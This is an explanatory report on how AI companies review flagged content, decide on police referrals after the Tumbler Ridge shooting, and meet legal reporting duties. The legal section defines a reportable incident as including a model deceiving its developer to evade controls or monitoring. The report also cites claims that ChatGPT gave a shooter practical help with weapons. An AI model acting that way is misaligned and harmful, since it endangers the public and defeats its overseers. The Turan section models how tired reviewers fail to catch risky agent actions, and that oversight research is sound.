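Even these partial figures are unusual in this field. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on only a few opaque classifiers to find abuse images that aren't yet in any database. They argue that OpenAI's published evaluation gives safety teams information they need to use such a system effectively. OpenAI's model card also covers known limitations and performance across demographic groups.

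The classifier is free, but organisations still have to pay people to check its flags, and a small forum could struggle to find someone able to look at the images. To get access to the classifier, an organisation must have a way to review flagged content and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which develops free safety software, says its tool Coop is the only free one that does both.

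### Predicting which automated decisions are wrong

Instead of sending every flag to a person, a company can let a language model decide most cases and try to predict when it is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested this approach to content moderation. Most of them work at Zefr, a company that analyses online content. Their system works in four steps:

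1. A language model reads a post and answers with a single digit: 0 if it doesn't break the rule, 1 if it does, 2 if there isn't enough evidence, and 3 if the rule doesn't clearly cover the case.
2. The system collects signs of doubt. These include the probabilities that the model gave to the different digits, the confidence that it reports and whether it answered 2 or 3.
3. A simple statistical model, trained on posts with known answers, uses these signs to estimate the chance that the language model is right.
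4. If that chance is below a threshold, the post goes to a person.

The company can use the difference between 2 and 3 to decide whom to ask. Ruth's first message might get a 2 because its meaning was unclear from the words alone, and an experienced reviewer could look for more context. A request for help with serving court papers might get a 3 if the company's rules didn't mention it. The people who write the rules should then see the request, or reviewers will keep facing the same question.

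The researchers tried the system with nine language models, all of them now old. They used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and compared their predictor with simpler rules based only on the model's token probabilities. For GPT-4o mini, the text test had about 900 decisions, of which 150 were wrong:

| Method | Decisions sent to a person | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Total cost |
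|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Best simple rule | 331 | 117 | 33 | 245 |
| Learned predictor | 148 | 105 | 45 | 140 |

The numbers of mistakes caught and missed follow from the paper's accuracy scores. The total penalty counts each missed mistake as 1 and each human review as 0.64, the ratio Bachar and colleagues used.

The learned predictor caught nearly as many mistakes as the simple rule with less than half as many reviews. The simple rule sent so many correct decisions to reviewers that it cost more than having no reviewers.

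The paper reports that the predictor reduces the cost from $132 under the simple rule to $38, a drop of 71 per cent. Its formula adds the costs of reviews and missed mistakes, then subtracts the value of every mistake that reviewers catch. Without that subtraction, the predictor costs about 43 per cent less than the simple rule and only about 7 per cent less than no review.

The ratio of 0.64 also depends on the assumption that missing a mistake costs little more than checking a decision. That assumption may suit a company that places adverts next to videos, but not one that looks for planned attacks. If a missed mistake cost as much as 100 reviews, the simple rule in the table would be cheaper than the predictor, because it missed 12 fewer mistakes. A company with such high stakes would have to change the predictor's threshold to send more cases to people. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge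 that real costs vary with severity.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the predictor cut the number of videos sent to a person from 90 to 20 but, judging by the accuracy scores, caught only about eight of the 45 mistakes, compared with about 30 for the simple rule. With the Qwen and Llama models, the predictor did not reduce the number of videos sent for review.

### When reviewers get tired

The staffing calculations above assume that a reviewer reads the hundredth case of the day as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens if that isn't true. It studies coding agents that ask a person for permission before doing something risky, such as deleting files. A guard, an automated check much like a safety classifier, decides which actions need permission.

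Turan, an independent researcher, first tested whether reviewers would agree about what is risky, using language models to play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Each labelled the same 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a company should expect some decisions to depend on who reviews the case.

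For fatigue, Turan used a formula instead of people or language models. A reviewer has a capacity *C*, the number of cases they can read before they tire. On case number *n*, the chance that they recognise a dangerous action is:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 50, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 50 cases. The chance of recognising danger then falls by two percentage points with each case, reaching 80 per cent at case 60 and 20 per cent at case 90. It remains at 20 per cent after that.

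Turan ran the 125 actions through this model and varied the share that the guard sent to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, the reviewer let more dangerous actions through when they had to read everything. The guard approves dangerous actions itself if it sends the reviewer too little, but if it sends too much, the reviewer becomes too tired to notice them.

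This result depends on the formula's assumption that reviewers get steadily worse once they pass their capacity. If real reviewers tire more slowly or recover after a break, the best share would be higher. The percentages are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions, about two thirds of them dangerous. The formula also leaves out the mistakes that real reviewers make even when they are fresh. Turan presents the result as a reason to study real people.

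Still, the formula shows how much fatigue could matter in the example with 51 reviewers. If each reviewer has a capacity of 50 and reads 100 cases, with the dangerous ones spread evenly through the day, they recognise about 76 per cent of the 95 dangerous exchanges in the queue. They miss about 23, compared with the five that the classifiers missed.

The company could limit each reviewer to 50 cases, but it would then need 102 reviewers a day. Ordering the queue by severity and deadline would be much cheaper. Each reviewer sees only about two dangerous cases a day, so if those are among the first 50, the formula predicts that nobody will miss them.

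## When do companies tell the police or a user's family?

A reviewer who recognises a dangerous case can close the account, but this does not stop the user from hurting somebody. The company may therefore make a referral, which means it chooses to tell an outside body, such as the police, about the user.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The company closed her account but didn't tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

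### The Tumbler Ridge case

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

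The Wall Street Journal reported a disagreement among staff that O'Leary's letter doesn't mention. In the Journal's account, relayed by Financial Express, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees read the messages. Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard. The company's leaders decided not to inform the authorities.

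Lawsuits by survivors and victims' families claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The suits also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). No court has yet tested these claims.

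OpenAI hasn't published the messages it reviewed. A September 2026 magazine article, summarised in Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, attributed the ban to a discussion of attacking a famous real mall, but didn't describe its sources.

After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's checks for returning banned users missed. O’Leary writes that the company found this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports, citing chat history and unnamed sources, that she discussed firearms, explosives, suicide and mass shootings with ChatGPT until February 2026, and that the chatbot gave her some practical help. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

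On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

The local police already knew her. Financial Express reports that officers had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. A referral might therefore have reached the people best placed to judge how serious the case was, or it might have led to no lasting action, as with the earlier police contact.

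The public learned of the banned account from the Wall Street Journal, 11 days after the attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát*.

### The lawsuits and the sealed chats

By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. In one, the province and the local school district are suing for money to cover the emergency response and a new school. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that they also want safety changes to ChatGPT. The suit's future became less certain when the provincial government lost an election. The departing attorney general has asked the incoming premier to confirm that the new government will continue it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler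 Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

A central legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, cites a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. In a motion filed on 18 November, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits and argued that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

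OpenAI is also trying to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed, McIntyre reports. The attorney general says the company gave the chats to the federal police but refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge a separate order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Until the June 2025 messages are public, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI misapplied its test or applied a bad test correctly.

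### What OpenAI changed

In June 2025, OpenAI's standard for telling the police was "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who had known about it might have said that it wasn't imminent.

Banning a user can make it harder to tell when a threat becomes imminent. A threat can be credible for months before that point. If the company closes the account at the credible stage and tells nobody, it will probably miss later signs that the user is about to act.

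OpenAI's April 2026 statement still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but under the flexible criteria, reviewers no longer need evidence that a user has stated the target, means and timing of an attack.

A user may leave these details out of a chat because they are planning elsewhere. US prosecutors allege that Van Rootselaar discussed weapons and possible targets on Discord, a messaging platform, with someone who has pleaded not guilty to conspiracy. A company that waits for every detail of a plan may not see the ones the user shares on another app.

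OpenAI describes its criteria only in outline, so the last two columns of this table are estimates. The cases are invented:

| What the reviewer reads | Details stated | Earlier test | Current test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man says he will shoot his manager on Friday with a rifle he has just bought | Target, means and timing | Refer | Refer |
| A student describes killing his classmates night after night and uploads a photo of himself with a gun | Target and means | Ban | Refer |
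| A user says everyone will know his name soon and that he has given away his belongings | None | Ban or dismiss | Depends on the reviewer |
| A novelist spends three weeks on a shooting in an invented town | All three, in fiction | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| A tenant says she could kill her landlord, then asks for help with a complaint | Target | Dismiss | Dismiss |

The second row resembles a real case from Texas. Mint, an Indian newspaper, relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, about a teenager who role-played shootings at his own school and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, though they had done so about a student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting.

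The Texas teenager hasn't committed any violence that the employees know of. This doesn't show whether the decision was right, because a dangerous person may change his mind or may not have acted yet.

A flexible test also makes it easier to refer someone like Ruth, who named a target and asked when he left home in the morning but never mentioned a weapon. A strict checklist would have prevented a referral because there was no weapon. With the flexible test, she depends on the reviewer reading far enough back to find the messages about small claims court, which a tired reviewer may not do.

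The flexible criteria predate the April statement, since O'Leary's February 2026 letter describes them. The letter says OpenAI began refining them with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked for the exact date. OpenAI had not answered similar questions the day before.

The date matters because O'Leary also writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. If the new criteria took effect before 10 February, reviewing accounts OpenAI had already banned could have led to a warning before the attack. A company that loosens its referral criteria should therefore apply them to old cases too.

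In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether to refer it, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). By 10 April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, Solomon said in meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

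### The number of referrals

The same Wall Street Journal report put OpenAI's usual number of referrals at about 15 to 30 a year. It also described a summer 2025 meeting where staff used about ten cases to work out their criteria. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, argued for more privacy.

OpenAI then said it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. That pace would mean over 800 a year, at least 27 times the upper end of the earlier range.

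The two figures are hard to compare because the first comes from unnamed sources and the second from the company, and they may not count the same things. Growth in ChatGPT's use could explain some of the rise, but use would have had to grow 27-fold to explain all of it. Some of the quarter's cases could also be older ones from a backlog.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how many users and conversations they came from. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter.

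OpenAI is more exact about government requests than about its own referrals to the police. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026. The authorities were already investigating in those cases, but a referral can start an investigation of someone they have never heard of, so the public has more reason to want details about referrals.

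OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company says the report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but hasn't committed to specific figures.

### Two referrals that led to court

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to news reports of two cases.

One report, from a Florida television station, concerns cyberstalking in South Palm Beach. It appears to be the same case that bzh.life, a Ukrainian news site, describes, citing the German newspaper Bild's account of court documents. In that account, a 25-year-old man discussed his former girlfriend's habits and favourite places with ChatGPT after she left him, then wrote that he intended to kidnap, rape and kill her. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company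 told the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Palm Beach.

The court sentenced him to eight years' probation. He may not contact her or own a gun, and he has to wear an electronic tag for two years.

This is good evidence that a referral can reach the right police force and lead to protection for a specific person. It is weaker evidence for the broader criteria, because the man had an obvious target and made direct threats, so his case might also have met the earlier test.

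The other case is from Brazil. Rijo cites a Kyrgyz news site's summary of a BBC report about a farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he meant to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

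If he was in custody for the 54 days before that, he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter, which began on 1 July.

The man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't tell whether a violent message was his own idea or an answer to something ChatGPT had suggested. Ruth's safety event points to the full exchange for the same reason, and a referral should include that exchange too.

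### Should companies refer more people?

One argument for more referrals is that companies can know things the police don't, because users tell chatbots things they may not tell anyone else. According to Tom's Hardware, British Columbia argues that OpenAI had the shooter's name, email address and rough location. OpenAI banned her without warning the police. A warning in June 2025 would have given them eight months to talk to her, speak to her family or look again at the guns in her home.

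In Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), threat assessment specialists described a rise in high-risk cases involving chatbots. They said that urgent cases had also involved other companies' models, which they declined to name. One cautioned that such cases don't prove that chatbots alone can cause violence, because a shooter usually has several motives and influences.

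One argument against telling the police is that it can harm people who were never going to hurt anyone. Armed officers may arrive at the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story. According to Mint, OpenAI argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. In some homes, it could cause more serious harm.

Police referrals could also affect people who are never referred. Someone with violent thoughts may be willing to describe them to a chatbot, but may keep quiet if they believe that a stranger is reading and may call the police. Then nobody has a chance to help. Everyone else would be using a private tool that also works as a surveillance system, under rules that a company wrote and can change.

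Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for openness about what companies do rather than more reports to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian policy clinic, is more concerned that keeping children off chatbots would still leave companies without rules for what to do when they detect alarming behaviour. The two positions are compatible. A government could require a company to publish its criteria and results without requiring it to refer more people.

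Companies currently have a lot of discretion. The privacy policy that covered Canadian users in June 2025 allowed OpenAI to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but didn't oblige it to. Google's and Anthropic's 2025 privacy policies also permitted disclosure to protect people's safety, but didn't commit the companies to it.

### What would settle the argument

Suppose reviewers at a large company see 1,000 serious cases a year, and ten of those users would go on to attack someone. These invented figures compare a narrow test with a broad one:

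| | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 25 | 800 |
| Would-be attackers referred | 4 | 9 |
| Would-be attackers missed | 6 | 1 |
| Other people referred | 21 | 791 |

The broad test adds 775 referrals and finds five more attackers, or one for every 155 extra referrals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the police can do with the information.

To apply the earlier formula for choosing thresholds, suppose a police visit to a harmless person does 1 unit of harm and an attack does 1,000. If the police can stop one in ten of the attackers they hear about, referring a real attacker prevents 100 units of harm on average, so a referral is worthwhile only if the chance of a real threat is above about 1 per cent. That chance is 0.65 per cent for the extra referrals the broad test would produce, so the company should keep the narrow test. If the police can stop one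 in five, the threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent, and the company should use the broad test.

Two people could therefore agree about the value of privacy and of a life, and still disagree because one trusts the police more. The most useful evidence would be a record of whether officers found a weapon, a plan or nothing after each referral, and whether anyone was harmed during the visit. A company can collect this only if the police report back. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police so that OpenAI could pass on information quickly, and the police could use the same contacts to report results.

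A company also needs to know what happened with the people it didn't refer. It could randomly sample users it banned for violence and ask an independent researcher to check court records a year or two later. If almost none had committed violence, the narrow test would look better. Solomon's request could also show how many old cases meet the new threshold. According to An ninh Thủ đô, families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because reporting one case would have meant reporting thousands. That count would show whether the number was anywhere near that high.

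The effect of referrals on users' candour is the hardest to measure. A company could count how often users mention violent thoughts before and after its referrals make the news. But a fall could mean that users had become less candid, that they had moved to another assistant, or that the news had deterred some who were testing the assistant's limits.

### When the danger is to the user

OpenAI's stated test for calling the police covers harm to others. When a user may harm themselves, ChatGPT shows local crisis services and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases it directs them to emergency help, but the user decides whether to call.

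The difference is reasonable because the person in danger is also the person whose privacy is at stake, and they may stop talking if they expect the police to come. But a crisis line helps only people willing to contact it, so OpenAI has added ways to tell someone close to the user.

In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, someone to notify when the user may need more support. Because the user chooses this person in advance, the feature answers much of the privacy objection. It can't help people who never set it up, and very isolated people may have no one to name.

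Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, but this doesn't let them read the conversations. If an automated system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. Teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account still get the teen version of ChatGPT, but nobody gets an alert, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

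Constantin reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and that it is working on alerts for temporary pauses. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her first account. Under today's rules, that ban could have triggered an alert to her mother, but only if their accounts were linked. When a user threatens others, a parent may be one of the people in danger, so alerting the family can't replace deciding whether to tell the police.

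### The October test of parents' alerts

Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of warranted crisis referrals. The organization's researchers also tested the alerts to parents by setting up more than a dozen new teen accounts, linking them to parent accounts, and writing explicitly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert during those sessions, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026).

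Four alerts did arrive in the wider testing, three about suicide or self-harm and one about an eating disorder. All four came from accounts with longer conversation histories.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), OpenAI told the researchers afterwards that accounts have to be linked for three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and that most of the testing may have finished before the three hours were up. Common Sense Media replied that this was true of some accounts but not all, and stood by its findings.

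The strength of the result depends on how many accounts were past the three-hour limit. If the system alerts parents in half of such conversations, there would be a 6 per cent chance of seeing no alerts from four accounts and a 0.4 per cent chance with eight, which would make bad luck a poor explanation for the lack of alerts in the larger group.

Human review could also have delayed some alerts until after the sessions ended. The system would still have been working, but an hour is a long delay when a child is suicidal. A better test would link the accounts days in advance, build up a normal history on each, and monitor the parent's phone for a day after the conversation.

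Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, parents need to know about it. Some will link the accounts because they are worried about their child that evening, and they may take three hours without an alert as good news. A notice on the parent's screen showing when alerts begin would fix this.

Other companies' assistants have the same problem. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. It found that the assistants handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better than before, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. Alerts to parents depend on the same recognition, so a teenager who never mentions suicide outright may not trigger one on any system.

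## Which incidents must be reported by law?

OpenAI's referral of the Florida man to the FBI was voluntary. Laws that require a report usually apply only after someone has been seriously harmed, or after a safety failure that makes serious harm more likely. Companies usually have no legal duty to report a request they successfully blocked, however alarming it was.

The clearest exception is child sexual abuse material in the United States. If a user uploads an image that appears to show a child being abused, the company has to report it even if its system blocked the upload.

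### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online service must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. The service must report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it has "actual knowledge" of the facts.

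The U.S. *REPORT Act* (2024) extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and to enticing a child into sexual activity. A company may also report abuse that someone appears to be planning, but it doesn't have to.

Requests to an AI assistant can be harder to classify than uploads, because the reporting duty was written mainly for images. If someone types a request for abuse material and the model produces nothing, a lawyer may have to decide whether the request was an apparent crime. OpenAI's 2025 policy of reporting requests as well as uploads makes this question less pressing.

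Companies don't have to search for this material, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. A service that never checks its users' images could report almost nothing without breaking this law. But a service that knowingly fails to report what it finds faces a fine. For services with at least 100 million monthly users, the fine is up to $850,000 for the first failure and up to $1 million for each later one. For smaller services, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000.

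The company must keep the reported material for a year after making a report. It can mostly decide what else to tell NCMEC about the user and the circumstances. With an AI assistant, the most useful detail may be whether the user uploaded the image or the model generated it, because an uploaded photograph could show a child who is still in danger.

Whether an employee looked at the image can also affect whether police need a warrant to open it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court allowed the police to open files without a warrant after Google had reported them through hash matching, although nobody at Google had viewed them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court required a warrant in a similar case. Relying entirely on automated reports spares a company's staff from seeing the images, but it may slow down the police in some places.

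### What the child safety counts measure

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 in the same period and gives a breakdown by detection method:

| How Anthropic found the material | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching with known images | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new or unlisted images | 2,018 | 13% |
| Other reports, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |
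| Not in any listed category | 254 | 2% |
| Total | 15,079 | 100% |

The three categories that Anthropic lists add up to 254 fewer than the total, at 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The remaining reports could fit none of the categories, or one of the figures could be wrong.

OpenAI made about 8.4 times as many reports as Anthropic, but this doesn't mean that abuse is 8.4 times as common among its users. The two companies' products have different users and features, and neither company's page gives how many people or images it checked.

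The companies may also count differently. OpenAI says it can file several reports about one user or image, and its total includes supplemental reports, which add information about the worst cases. A report can contain many images or none. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content, 371 fewer than the number of reports it filed, so at least 371 reports contained no content.

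Suppose two companies each have 10 million users, 1,000 of whom upload four abuse images each. The first company detects 90 per cent of the images and files a report for each one, which makes 3,600 reports. The second detects 45 per cent of the offenders and files one report per person, which makes 450. Both companies have the same amount of abuse, but the first appears to have eight times as much because it detects a larger share and reports each image rather than each person.

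A company's own trend is only slightly easier to interpret. OpenAI's reports rose by 69 per cent from the 75,027 it made in the first half of 2025. The rise could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or some combination.

The reports are also a small part of a safety team's work. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 750 for every report it made to NCMEC. Most of those bans presumably did not involve children, and few other reasons for a ban would require a report.

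### Critical safety incidents in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the developers of the most powerful models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

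All three laws apply to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A business that only builds an assistant on someone else's model has no duty to report under them.

The laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
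- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control.

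Deception by a model is the only incident that must be reported before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a company's most dangerous model but hadn't yet used it to hurt anyone, the theft wouldn't be a critical safety incident.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In all three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

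The 24-hour rule applies only when an event meets the definition of a *critical safety incident* and poses an imminent risk. In most cases somebody will already have been hurt, and the rule will help only if more people are in danger.

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these laws set no fine for failing to report.

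From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors each year. These audits cover the part of the law about safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different part. An auditor could therefore check a company's procedure for identifying incidents without checking whether the company reported every one.

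### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single death; serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Two sets of reporting rules use this idea. The first covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which normally include models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the US states' threshold. Providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

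The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns that phrase into specific deadlines. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send a first report within:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

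The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Companies that haven't signed must still meet the Act's own requirement.

This duty has applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

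The second set of rules covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general assistant usually isn't high-risk, though a company could build a high-risk product on the same model. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027.

### Yearly reports on crisis referrals

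California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots but may include some general-purpose assistants.

Operators must have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention once a year how many referrals their chatbots made. The report can't contain personal information, and the law doesn't require operators to report individual deaths.

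The number of referrals will be hard to interpret without the number of cases the chatbot missed. If 1,000 users need a referral and the chatbot recognises 740 of them, the operator reports 740. A rival with as many users in need but a much worse classifier might report 300 and look safer.

### The deadlines compared

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
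|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law on child exploitation | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material, child sex trafficking or enticement | Online services, to NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible | For the largest services, $850,000, then $1 million | In force |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | In force |
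| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers, to the state emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
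| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Model providers, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | System providers, to national market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by each country | Original start August 2026; Commission proposed a delay |
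| California SB 243 | Operating a companion chatbot | Operators, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses | In force, but no reports due yet |

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that at 9:00 on 1 March 2027, a company learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and it confirms this on 10 March. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9:00 on 4 March, before it has confirmed the incident. Its report to California is due on 16 March if it "discovered" the incident on 1 March, or on 25 March if discovery requires confirmation.

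Under all these laws, the duty to report depends in some way on what the company knows. A company may not count as knowing about a flag that nobody has read, so one with a long review queue could have more time to report than one that reads its flags promptly. Regulators could remove this advantage by starting the reporting period when a well-run company would have read the flag.

### Three cases

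Suppose Ruth's company trained its own model, is large enough for all the state and EU rules to apply, and has signed the EU's code. Suppose also that the two laws that start in January 2027 are already in force.

Suppose a user asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, and the system blocks the request after the classifier gives it a score of 0.97. Nobody has been harmed and the safeguard worked, so the company doesn't have to report the request under any of the laws in the table. It can still ban the user or tell the police. If the same user had uploaded an image of child abuse, the company would have had to report it to NCMEC once it knew about the image.

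**A classifier outage.** The weapons classifier stops working for six hours, and the system fails open. Engineers later search the transcripts and find 12 answers that gave real help with biological weapons, but no sign that anyone has used the information.

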